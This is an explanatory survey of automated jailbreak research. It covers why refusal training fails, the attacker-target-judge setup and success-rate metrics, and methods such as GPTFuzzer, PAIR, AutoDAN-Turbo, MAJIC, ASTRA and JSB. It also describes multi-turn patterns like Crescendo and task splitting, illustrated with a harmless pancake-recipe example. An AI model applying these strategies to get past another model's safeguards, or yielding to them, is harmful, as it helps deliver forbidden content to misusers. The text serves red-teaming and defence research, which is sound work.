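# Automated jailbreaks that combine multi-turn conversation with single-message strategies

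## What a jailbreak is and who takes part in an automated one

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give an answer its safety training should make it refuse. Early jailbreaks were elaborate role-play scenes or lists of odd rules for the reply, which people wrote by hand and shared on social media after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Writing them took patience and skill. In an automated jailbreak, a language model writes the messages instead. This *attacker model* sends them to the *target model*, the model under attack, and a *judge*, usually a third model, decides whether the target's reply fulfils the forbidden request.

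Companies define "jailbreak" slightly differently. In a 2026 post on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic defines it as any unusual way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the word for getting past the model's own trained refusals, and OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests with the production safeguards switched off. Most academic experiments also target the model itself, though anyone who tests a commercial model through its public interface may be hitting a filter without knowing it. A count of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger because, as Anthropic points out, some unlock minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful output.

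### Why a model that refuses may still answer

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a large and varied collection of writing. It then learns to follow instructions and goes through safety training. For years the core of safety training was refusal training, in which the developer collects harmful requests and trains the model to turn them down. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a yes-or-no decision, in which the model should comply if the user's message is safe and refuse if it is unsafe.

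They also show how refusal training can go wrong, using two questions about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. Both questions asked o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model, for the same technical figures. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Refusal training had taught the model to react to a question's apparent intent, which the asker controls.

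OpenAI's remedy, introduced with GPT-5, was *safe-completion* training, which grades the reply instead of the request. Two reward models score each reply between 0 and 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the target's reward is the product, $r = h \cdot s$. A plainly dangerous reply has $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however useful it is. In a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed, the new method made a model safer on ambiguous requests and left it about as safe as before on openly malicious ones.

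Newer models can refuse more jailbreak attempts, but jailbreaks have not gone away. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

The usual account of why presentation matters so much goes back to 2023, when Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes.

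The researchers use the term *competing objectives* for conflicts between the goals of training. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a message that makes it impossible to do all three. In one demonstration, the researchers told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeing phrase. Instruction training rewards the model for following a harmless request like this. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be a very unusual continuation in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer.

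*Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model has skills that its safety training didn't cover, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, GPT-4 could read and answer questions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable-looking string of characters, but it had probably never been trained to refuse one.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. (A mild example asked what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign.) Asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to none. The agreeing opening raised GPT-4's figure to 22%. When the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!", the figure dropped to 6%, which is decent evidence that the agreement itself caused most of the increase. The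 agreeing opening never worked on Claude v1.3, but Base64 got answers to 38% of the requests from Claude and 34% from GPT-4. A message that combined several tricks got answers to 81% from Claude and 94% from GPT-4. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison succeeded against each model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was nearly immune to Base64 attacks because it could not read Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, since each new skill also gives attackers a new way in. They noticed a similar limit to patching. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but it remained vulnerable to the other attacks.

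Those percentages are now out of date, but later papers still use the two causes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalization to test whether a model that resists tricks individually can fail against them in combination. In 2023, however, the two causes were hypotheses about closed models that Wei and colleagues could study only from outside.

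In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of two small open models under an attack that gets the model to continue a text when it should refuse. They found a few attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in a text) that pushed towards refusal, and others that pushed towards continuation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, multiplying the output of three refusal heads by five cut the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 16% to 4.4%. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. These results show competing objectives quite directly, but they come from old, small models and a single kind of attack.

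The two causes are better established than the division between them. *Adversarial Poetry*, an attack that puts requests into verse, looks like mismatched generalization, while its successor, which uses stories, looks more like competing objectives. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) acknowledges that both mechanisms probably operate at the same time. That seems right, and the two causes explain why there are so many jailbreaks better than they explain any particular one.

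### The three parties and the notation

Most attacks with an attacker model treat the target as a black box. The attacker can send text and read the replies, but it cannot see the target's weights, the probabilities behind each word, the developer's hidden instructions or any classifier protecting it. An ordinary customer has the same access, which is why this setting interests people who worry about misuse.

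Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that run over several messages, write the exchange down compactly. Call the forbidden request $x$ and the target model $M$. A *turn* is one message to the target and its reply. At turn $t$ the attacker sends the message $q_t$, and the reply is

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, that is, every earlier message together with its reply. The new pair $(q_t, r_t)$ then joins the history, and the next turn begins.

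Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give out pancake recipes. The attacker's first message might ask what eggs do in a batter, and the model explains, because that isn't a recipe. The second message asks for something a little closer to a recipe, and the model answers with the first exchange in its context. By the third turn, the history may already contain half a recipe, and the response $r_3$ depends on that history as well as on the wording of the message $q_3$.

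A single-message attack is the case $T = 1$, where $T$ is the number of turns. The history $H_0$ is empty and the formula reduces to $r_1 = M(q_1)$, so any persuasion or disguise must fit into $q_1$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *SEMA* to argue that research on multi-turn attacks includes research on single-message attacks.

The formula does not specify how $q_t$ is chosen. A *static attacker* writes the whole list $q_1, \dots, q_T$ before the conversation starts, knowing only $x$. An *interactive attacker* reads each reply before it writes the next message. This lets it recover from a refusal, but it has far more possible conversations to search through. Feng and colleagues, whose own attacker is static, also warn that a few polite deflections from the target can lead an interactive attacker off the subject.

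The judge receives the forbidden request and the reply and returns a verdict, in the simplest case a 1 or a 0 for the last reply, $J(r_T, x)$. It has to check whether the reply provides what was requested, as well as whether it refuses. If the request is for a pancake recipe, an essay on the history of pancakes should score 0 because it contains no recipe, even though it refuses nothing. Wei and colleagues labelled some 5,500 replies by hand, with a separate label for unclear cases, such as a model explaining how to make a bath bomb when the question was about a bomb. Automated attacks produce replies much faster than people can label them, so most researchers now use a model as the judge. Some attacks also use a judge's verdicts during the conversation to decide whether to continue, rephrase or start again. A judge used this way is an *in-loop judge*.

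### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of forbidden requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. If an attacker tries 20 requests and the judge counts the attack as successful for 13, the rate is 13/20, or 65%.

A paper's success rate depends on what it puts in the denominator. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate for a request as the average of the judge's ones and zeros over all the attack messages aimed at it. Suppose there are four requests with ten messages each, of which 10, 1, 1 and 0 succeed. Counting messages gives 12 out of 40, or 30%, while counting requests on which anything worked gives 3 out of 4, or 75%, from the same replies. Zhang and colleagues count requests, which is the more natural choice when the attacker can try again. Counting requests also makes the rate depend on the attacker's *budget*, meaning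 the turns, retries, restarts and strategies it may use for each request.

AdvBench is one of two lists of forbidden requests that researchers often use. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The version that later researchers use contains 520 short, direct requests for something harmful.

HarmBench is about the same size but covers more kinds of request. Mazeika and colleagues summarized the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote 510 requests that would break laws or widely held norms. The requests span seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Of these, 200 are "standard" requests that stand on their own, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background and 110 come with an image. The researchers set aside 100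 requests for developing methods and 410 for testing. Work on multi-turn attacks commonly uses only the 159 standard requests in the test portion. Each request then changes a method's score by about 0.6 of a percentage point, so a gap of two or three points between methods reflects a difference of only a few requests.

### Why researchers attack their own models automatically

Developers attack their own models to find weaknesses before others do, a practice called red teaming. People first did this by hand, but Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual red teaming cannot keep up because people cannot write enough messages to cover everything a general-purpose model might encounter. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing jailbreaks took a lot of human ingenuity and broke easily. A developer who trains against one clever message also learns little about similar ones, as the role-play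 attacks on Claude v1.3 had shown.

An attacker model can generate many related jailbreaks, which a developer can use for both testing and training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of difficult test prompts. Half came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, to check whether the model could resist attacks beyond those it was trained on. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they were still blocked, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

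*Jailbroken* had already used this idea in a small way. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words in a request so that an attack could obscure them. They also asked models to invent their own disguises, and Claude came up with Base64 without being given an example. At the end of the paper, they listed automated jailbreak discovery and the effect of multi-round conversation among the open questions.

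Much of the later work on multi-turn jailbreaks automated only part of the attack. Feng and colleagues divide this work into fixed scripts, which experts must write and which vary little, and pipelines in which a model fills in a *template*, fixed wording with a slot for any forbidden request. Human-written plans help because every extra turn multiplies the possible messages and replies, and a plan keeps the search for a working attack manageable. A *strategy*, a general description of how to present a request, gives a model more room than a template because the model can write many different messages from it. But someone still has to choose the strategy for each message and decide where the conversation should go. The open question is whether one attacker model can choose the strategies, write the messages and plan the conversation itself.

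## Strategies for a single message and how models find them

Papers on single-message jailbreaks often confuse finished prompts, templates and strategies. A finished prompt is the exact text that the target model receives. A template is a prompt with a slot for the request. A strategy is an approach that a person or a model must still turn into a message.

For the model that must never give out pancake recipes, a template could be a paragraph that sets a scene in a cookery school and leaves a gap for the request. Filling the gap with "a pancake recipe" produces one finished prompt, and filling it with "a waffle recipe" produces another. The strategy behind both is to present the request as part of a story. Given only that description, an attacker model could set the story on a ship or write it as a letter from an aunt, and the two messages might not share a single phrase.

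Early papers used the term "jailbreak prompt" in different senses. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a general template, while *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the finished text, with the request already inserted into the template.

A template that a model rewords is a borderline case. It is a new template, since it still has a slot that takes any request, but it uses the same strategy. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a popular handwritten template and a model's rewrite of it on eight target models. The original succeeded on 57% of requests on average and the rewrite on 52%. Yu and colleagues also found that plain rewriting did about as well as the human original.

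A template is one way of carrying out a strategy, and the practical difference between attack methods is whether they reuse the template or the strategy for the next request. Methods are harder to classify when a model reads an old template and writes a new story in the same style. The output is another template, but it keeps almost none of the old wording, so the model has reused the original's strategy, even though nobody wrote that strategy down.

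### Handwritten templates and their mutations

Liu, Deng and colleagues made an early attempt to sort the handwritten jailbreaks. They collected 78 templates from a website where people shared them, and three of the researchers labelled each template independently before settling their disagreements. They ended up with ten patterns in three types:

| Type | What the template does | Patterns | Templates |
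|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Moves the request into a game, story or experiment | Character role play, assumed responsibility, research experiment | 76 |
| Attention shifting | Turns the question into a different task | Text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution, translation | 5 |
| Privilege escalation | Tries to make the model drop its restrictions altogether | Superior model, "sudo" mode, simulated jailbreaking | 14 |

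The counts add up to 95 because some templates belong to more than one type. People were therefore already combining strategies by hand in early 2023. The researchers found that privilege-escalation templates that used several techniques were more likely to succeed.

GPTFuzzer, built by Yu and colleagues, automates the production of templates. It borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs until something breaks. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates. In each round it picks one, has ChatGPT alter it, inserts a forbidden request and sends the result to the target. A small classifier judges the reply, and the new template joins the pool if it worked. ChatGPT alters templates by writing a new one in the same style, merging two, adding text, shortening or rephrasing.

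Against weak targets, the best human-written template was nearly enough on its own. It got answers to 99 of 100 requests from both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, an open model with little safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to jailbreak: the best human-written template worked on 20 requests, and at least one of the 77 worked on 54. With a budget of 50,000 queries, GPTFuzzer produced a single template that worked on 60.

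When Yu and colleagues started GPTFuzzer only with templates that had never worked on Llama-2, it still produced one that succeeded on 53% of requests. They think the failed templates contained sound techniques in wording that the model had learned to refuse. When they limited the system to one kind of alteration at a time, merging two templates did best, at 47%, while rephrasing reached only 32%.

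### Why fixed templates are easy to detect

Most of a template's wording stays the same between uses, so a developer who has seen the template once can add it to the safety training or write a filter for its phrases. The templates that Chu and colleagues took from the internet averaged 677 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 15 for a plain request, so a filter has a lot of constant text to match.

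Their results suggest that developers have done this. The most effective of their templates worked on 99% of requests against Vicuna and on none against Llama 3. Yet Llama 3 answered 39% of the same requests when the researchers asked them plainly, so adding the template made it less likely to answer. It answered that many because the list included subjects, such as political campaigning, on which models refuse less often. The most likely explanation for the drop is that Llama 3 had learned to refuse the template's familiar wording regardless of the request inside it.

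Mutating a template helps for a while. Yu and colleagues show a template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT, failed after an update, and worked again once they added new text at the beginning. But they acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions and structures with the human-written originals. GPTFuzzer also leaves the request itself unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch it. Chu and colleagues found that even lightweight defence models completely stopped the attacks in this family because the prompts had such similar patterns.

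Handwritten templates are still in use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who were attacking deployed safeguards. Each jailbreak transforms the request in a fixed way, without needing a model to write the prompt, and some combine several strategies. Defenders can easily detect a template once they have a copy, so a private template can keep working much longer than one from a public website.

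### PAIR revises one message

An attacker model can write a new message for each request instead of reusing wording. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR).

In PAIR, the attacker model receives the forbidden request and writes a message. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply fulfils the request. If it doesn't, the attacker gets back its message, the reply and the verdict, assesses what to improve and writes another version. The attacker sees all its earlier attempts, but PAIR is still a single-message attack because the target sees each message with no history.

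Chao and colleagues gave the attacker instructions for one of three strategies: role play, logical appeal or endorsement by an authority. They call each set of instructions a "template", which adds to the confusion because the text goes to the attacker, not the target.

PAIR ran 30 parallel attempts per request with at most three messages in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. On 100 requests, it succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4. Ten of the most popular handwritten templates averaged 56%, 17% and 3% on the same models. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama-2, and on 3% and 0% against two early Claude models.

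Much of PAIR's strength came from trying many fresh openings, so the word "refinement" is slightly misleading about why it worked. Most successes came on the first or second message, and further revisions helped less and less. When the researchers let the chains of revision run past 50 messages, results got worse because the attacker was repeating itself. They therefore preferred 30 short attempts to a few long ones.

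The choice of strategy mattered a lot, and the best one depended on the model. Role play produced 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna, where authority endorsement was usually the weakest. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that authority endorsement was the best of the three strategies on Mistral-7B, with a 69% success rate after three rounds. Counting a request as a success if any of the three worked raised the rate to 88%. Some of that gain comes from having three times as many attempts, but the strategies also succeeded on different requests, so an attacker that can pick the right one for each request has a lot to gain.

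### AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library

PAIR starts over with each new request. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, built a system that keeps information from earlier requests. They criticized previous attacks that used explicit strategies because people had to invent the strategies and each method typically used only one at a time. The second criticism fits PAIR, which gives each parallel attempt a single strategy, but it is less fair to handwritten jailbreaks, since some of the 78 templates from 2023 combined types and Wei and colleagues had also tested combined attacks.

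AutoDAN-Turbo has an attacker, a target, a scorer and a summariser, all of them language models, plus a library that starts empty. In the warm-up phase, the attacker may use any strategy. It writes a message $P$, the target gives a reply $R$, and the scorer gives the reply a score $S$ from 1 (no help with the forbidden request) to 10 (full compliance). The system repeats this for many requests and logs every triple $(P, R, S)$.

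The summariser then compares pairs of log entries. If $S_j > S_i$, something in message $P_j$ presumably made it work better than $P_i$. The summariser names and briefly defines this difference, and attaches $P_j$ as an example. This follows from the developers' definition of a strategy as text that leads to a higher score when added.

AutoDAN-Turbo files each strategy under a numerical representation of $R_i$, the lower-scoring of the two replies. When the target later gives a similar reply, the system retrieves the strategies filed under the closest matches and ranks them by how much they raised the score. If one strategy produced a large gain, the attacker gets only that one. If the gains were moderate, it gets several and may combine them. If the library has only poor strategies for this kind of reply, the attacker is told to avoid those and devise something else. The system adds new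 strategies to the library as the attack continues.

Liu, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 88.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. Across the targets they tested with HarmBench, the average success rate was 74.3% higher than the next-best method's.

The weak point in the design is the summariser's explanation of why one message scored higher than another. Two messages can differ in tone, length, setting and detail all at once, and the target's replies vary by chance, so a higher score doesn't prove that the summariser identified the difference that mattered. A wrong explanation may still be useful to the attacker, especially with a successful message attached, but the library is less reliable as evidence of why messages worked than of which ones did.

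### Three ways to choose the next strategy

AutoDAN-Turbo chooses a strategy by looking at the target's last reply. Systems from 2026 make the choice on other grounds.

*MAJIC*, by Qi, Shao and colleagues (AAAI 2026), describes a system that takes into account which strategy has just failed. The researchers wrote its pool of strategies for disguising a request, which covers hypothetical settings, altered language, professional roles, reversed meaning and literary forms. If one disguise fails, an attacker model rewrites the message with another, so a single prompt can accumulate several disguises.

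To learn which disguise to try next, the researchers practised on a small open model, Llama-3-8B, with 50 requests. For every pair of disguises $i$ and $j$ they calculated

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\text{successes with } j \text{ after } i \text{ had failed}}{\text{failures of } i}.$$

If role play failed on 20 requests and a literary disguise then succeeded on 15 of them, the entry for that pair would be 0.75. MAJIC turns these rates into probabilities for choosing the next disguise, then adjusts the probabilities during the real attack based on what works on the target.

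On HarmBench, MAJIC's success rate was 96.2% against Qwen-2.5-7B, 93.5% against Gemma-2-9B, 98.5% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 95.7% against GPT-4o. Its rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lower, at 41.2%, but none of the six rival methods exceeded 4% on that model. A single query to GPT-4o succeeded only about 12% of the time, so most of MAJIC's success on that model came from later attempts.

Qi and colleagues also tested the same pool of disguises without the learning. Against GPT-4o, trying the disguises in a fixed order succeeded on 68.5% of requests, and trying them in a random order succeeded on 65.2%. The full system scored about 27 points higher than the fixed order, which is the best evidence in this group of papers that choosing strategies well matters, separately from having good ones. But the comparison removes both the practice results and the live adjustments, so it can't show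 which of them helped more.

*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026) chooses strategies to suit each request. Its library starts empty, like AutoDAN-Turbo's, but it also keeps failures. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, and another model writes up the lesson. Strategies that score 10 go into an "effective" library with advice on reusing them, those that score between 5 and 10 go into a "promising" one with suggestions for improvement, and those that score lower go into an "ineffective" one with a note on what to avoid. For each new request, ASTRA finds the most similar earlier requests and gives the attacker three entries from each library.

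The researchers tested ASTRA on eight targets with 400 HarmBench requests and at most ten queries for each. Its average success rate was 80.6%, against 60.0% for the next-best method. The rate ranged from 36.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and was 93.8% on GPT-4o. On Llama-3-8B, ASTRA reached 54.5%, less than the 68.0% for ReNeLLM, an older method that rewrites a request and nests it in an innocent-looking scenario.

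Liu, Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system and retested it on five of the targets. The full version averaged 71.9%. The average fell to 58.6% without the effective library, to about 65% when either of the other two was removed, and to 48.5% with no retrieval at all. The library clearly helps, but a capable attacker model can still do a lot in ten attempts with no stored strategies.

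They also gave the finished library to other attacker models. Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than GLM-4.5, the model that built the library, succeeded on 86.0% of requests against GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B may have applied the strategies in its own words, but the test doesn't establish this, because each entry also includes examples it could have imitated.

The newest system here, from October 2026, bases its choice on what was wrong with the reply. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, call it JSB, for Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit. Jev is a judge model that gives probabilities for a preset list of answers instead of writing out an opinion. JSB uses it to estimate the probability that the target engaged with the forbidden request, $P_{\text{engage}}$, and to rate how specific the reply is on a scale from 0 to 1, $S$. The score is the product:

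$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \cdot S.$$

Suppose the target agrees to share its pancake recipe but writes only "mix the ingredients and fry them". Engagement might be 0.9 and specificity 0.2, which gives a score of 0.18. A flat refusal would also score close to zero but calls for a different response, so JSB has rules for telling the two apart. If the target is engaging and the score has gone up, the attacker keeps its approach and works on the reply's specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. If the target isn't engaging or the score has stalled, the attacker switches to a strategy it hasn't tried. Once it has tried them all, it restarts from the best point that any of six parallel attempts has reached.

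Tan and colleagues compared JSB with three earlier methods on 100 AdvBench requests. One of the three was TAP, a relative of PAIR that drops unpromising messages before sending them. All four used the same attacker model and had ten queries per request. These are the success rates in percent:

| Method | Five open models (average) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
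| PAIR | 58.8 | 22 | 39 | 2 |
| TAP | 72.6 | 62 | 67 | 15 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| JSB | 84.4 | 66 | 78 | 19 |

AutoDAN-Turbo is less than a point ahead of PAIR on the open models here, although it was far ahead on most targets in Qi and colleagues' tests. The lower query limit probably explains much of the difference, since AutoDAN-Turbo averaged about 26 queries per request against GPT-4o in those tests and was limited to ten here. JSB's lead over TAP is also fairly small on two of the three commercial models. With 40 queries, JSB reached 31% against Claude Haiku 5.5, while TAP reached 25%.

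JSB held up much better than TAP with a weaker attacker model. Replacing the attacker with Vicuna-13B lowered JSB's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 86% to 78%, and TAP's from 76% to 32%. JSB's detailed diagnosis may partly compensate for a weak attacker, but these experiments can't isolate its effect because they compare whole systems, and JSB also differs from the other methods in its strategies and restarts.

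### Invention or recombination

MAJIC and JSB use strategies written by people and don't invent their own. MAJIC draws on a pool of them, and JSB switches among four that its developers wrote for getting past a refusal: role play, obfuscation, appeals to authority and splitting the request into pieces. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list may keep JSB from finding anything new.

The claim that models invent strategies rests on AutoDAN-Turbo and ASTRA. AutoDAN-Turbo says it discovers strategies "from scratch", and its strategy library starts empty. But the attacker model was trained on a large part of the internet, where people have discussed jailbreaks since ChatGPT came out. If it produces a role-play scene when told to use any strategy it likes, it may be repeating something from its training data. The summariser has to avoid duplicating strategies already in the library,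 but no step checks new strategies against published ones.

The examples in the two papers look like recombinations of known strategies. The strategy on the first page of Liu, Li and colleagues' paper combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. The July 2024 version of PAIR already used authority endorsement, and advertisers have used both for much longer. All three sample prompts in ASTRA's overview diagram give the target a profession, which is role play, another known strategy. ASTRA's libraries kept growing over 5,000 queries, but that growth isn't evidence of new ideas, because two entries can describe the same idea under different names.

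A few examples can't settle whether models invent new strategies. Researchers could test this by mixing machine-found strategies with human ones and asking people who don't know which is which to sort them into an existing catalogue. Any machine-found strategy that didn't fit the catalogue might be new. It would then have to succeed on requests where the known strategies, and combinations of them, had failed with the same number of queries. The most convincing test would be to train an attacker model only on text from before a particular jailbreak became public, then see whether it could find that jailbreak.

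The closest existing result is small. Liu, Li and colleagues added seven published human strategies to AutoDAN-Turbo's library, and its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. The system had apparently missed some strategies that people had found. No comparable experiment shows a machine-found strategy succeeding where every known human strategy fails. So far, there is good evidence that automation improves the selection and combination of known strategies, but little evidence that it finds new ones.

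## Weakened and disguised requests spread over a conversation

An attacker can ask for the forbidden material a little at a time over several turns, or use the early turns to make the last request look innocent.

In a *weakened request*, the attacker asks for something milder, more general or less complete than their goal. In a *disguised request*, they ask for the goal itself in a form that hides the request's purpose. For the model that must never give out pancake recipes, "What do eggs do in a batter?" is a weakened request, because even a perfect answer isn't a recipe. A request for a story in which a grandmother reads her recipe card aloud, quantities included, is a disguised request, because a good answer would contain the recipe.

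A request is weakened if a complete answer to it would fall short of the attacker's goal. If a complete answer would achieve the goal, the attacker has asked for the goal itself, openly or in disguise. A request can be both weakened and disguised. For example, an attacker might hide the purpose in a story where a grandmother reads out only the ingredients, which are just part of the goal. Single-message attacks mostly rely on disguise, because an attacker who weakens a request needs another turn to ask for the rest.

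Whether a request counts as weakened or disguised depends on the attacker's goal, which the target can't see. A cook with no interest in pancakes might ask the same question about eggs, so nobody can identify a weakened request from its wording alone.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the attacker already has the ingredients, quantities and mixing instructions, and now asks how hot the pan should be. This is a weakened request because it asks for a temperature rather than a whole recipe. The question is harmless on its own, but the answer completes the recipe. The harm lies in the answers taken together, so a judge that scores only the last reply, $J(r_T, x)$, would count the attack as a failure. Detecting this case requires a judge that evaluates the whole conversation, $J(H_T, x)$. Zhang and colleagues' framework accepts either kind of judge.

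The case changes if the last message is "Now write all of that on one card." Read alone, this message contains no specific request. After the earlier turns, it is a request for the complete recipe, disguised by its reliance on the history. Anyone classifying a message $q_t$ therefore has to read it together with the history $H_{t-1}$.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles*, put this idea into a formula. They picture safety training as a threshold. Each message $p$ has a harmfulness $V_p$, and the target refuses if $V_p$ is greater than $\tau$. The forbidden request $T$, asked plainly, is over the threshold. The attacker looks for a history $H$ and a last message $p_n$ such that

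$$V_{p_n} < \tau < V_T \quad \text{and} \quad V_{H \oplus p_n} \approx V_T,$$

where $H \oplus p_n$ is the history and the last message read together. In words, the last message looks harmless by itself, but in context it asks for as much as the original request. This works only if the target reacts mainly to the latest message. A target that weighed the whole conversation would refuse, because the combined harmfulness is still over the threshold.

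The other hard case is a request so weak that its answer is useless. For example, an attacker who wants a pancake recipe might ask what people eat for breakfast. The definition covers this question because it is more general than the goal. Asking it first can establish a harmless subject, so that the attacker can ask for more in the next message, but if it is the final message, the attack has failed. An attacker risks a refusal by weakening a request too little and may run out of turns by weakening it too much.

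### Intent drift

*Intent drift* occurs when an attack unintentionally moves away from its goal, so that the target's answer is harmless. An attacker who wants the recipe might ask about batter, follow up on a remark about Brittany, and end up with several paragraphs on Breton tourism. The attacker never gets the recipe, even though the target never refuses. Weakening a request also moves the conversation away from the goal, but the attacker does it deliberately and intends to return.

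Sun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that attacks over several turns often deviated in this way and produced "pseudo-successful" jailbreaks. One cause is that the target model deflects requests.

The attacker model's own safety training can be another cause. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, used attacker models to build a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six messages to the target, covering 2,665 distinct forbidden requests. Ordinary safety-trained models often refused to write an attack for a forbidden request, or wrote something that no longer matched it, so the researchers first trained their attackers on successful examples.

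They also screened every script for drift, using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a forbidden request $x$ and a script $Q$, they calculated

$$\text{faith}(x, Q) = \cos(\text{Enc}(x), \text{Enc}(Q)),$$

where $\text{Enc}$ produces the list of numbers and a value near 1 means that the two texts are close. They discarded scripts that scored below a set value.

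This filter is fairly crude. It might accept questions about the history of pancakes in place of a request for a pancake recipe, since the subjects are nearly the same, and it might reject a well-disguised request because the subject is hidden. It also checks only the attacker's messages, so judges have to catch scripts that stay on the subject but get a harmless answer. Feng and colleagues address drift earlier, by training their attacker with a reward that accounts for it.

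### Four conversation patterns

Researchers have automated several ways to move a conversation from a harmless opening to a forbidden answer. In each, people set part of the attack by hand and left the rest to a model.

In *Crescendo*, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2024, the attacker opens with a harmless question about the subject and moves closer to the goal in small steps that build on the target's replies. If the target has just explained what eggs do in a batter, the next message can ask how the number of eggs changes the result. According to Zhang and colleagues' breakdown, Crescendo's developers set one strategy for every request. A model writes each message after reading the latest reply.

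*Foot-in-the-Door* starts by getting the target to agree to small requests. It is named after a sales technique based on people being more willing to do a large favour once they have done a small one. Here too the developers fixed the strategy, but a model drafts the series of messages before the conversation begins and revises any the target refuses.

Foot-in-the-Door might be hard to distinguish from Crescendo from a transcript alone, since both move in small steps. Crescendo is meant to work because of what the earlier replies contain, while Foot-in-the-Door relies on the target having complied before. The comparison with salesmanship is only an analogy. A simpler explanation is that after several helpful replies, another may just be the most natural way to continue the text, as it was after the agreeing opening that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023.

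*ActorAttack*, which Zhang and colleagues call ActorBreaker, works towards the goal by asking about related people and things, or "actors". For a pancake recipe, these might include a famous breakfast cook, a company that makes griddles and a village with a pancake race. Questions about any of them are innocent and can lead towards the recipe. The developers chose the actor-based approach, but a model generates the actors for each request, so the model contributes more of the strategy than in the other two systems. The model also drafts the questions in advance. If questions about one actor don't lead to the goal, the system can switch to another.

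Foot-in-the-Door and ActorAttack plan their messages beforehand, like a static attacker, but read the replies and make repairs, like an interactive one. In all three systems, people also wrote the rules for when to retry, start again or stop.

An attacker can also split a task into parts and ask for each part separately. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists a tactic of this kind used by professional red-teamers, who send a series of turns that seem harmless in isolation but add up to a harmful request. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) automated a simple form of it in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They fixed the format and the points of division by hand, and a model supplied the words that varied between requests. Mascellino (2026), reporting on logs of real attackers' prompts in *Cybercriminals Bypass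 AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, says that criminals use the same approach.

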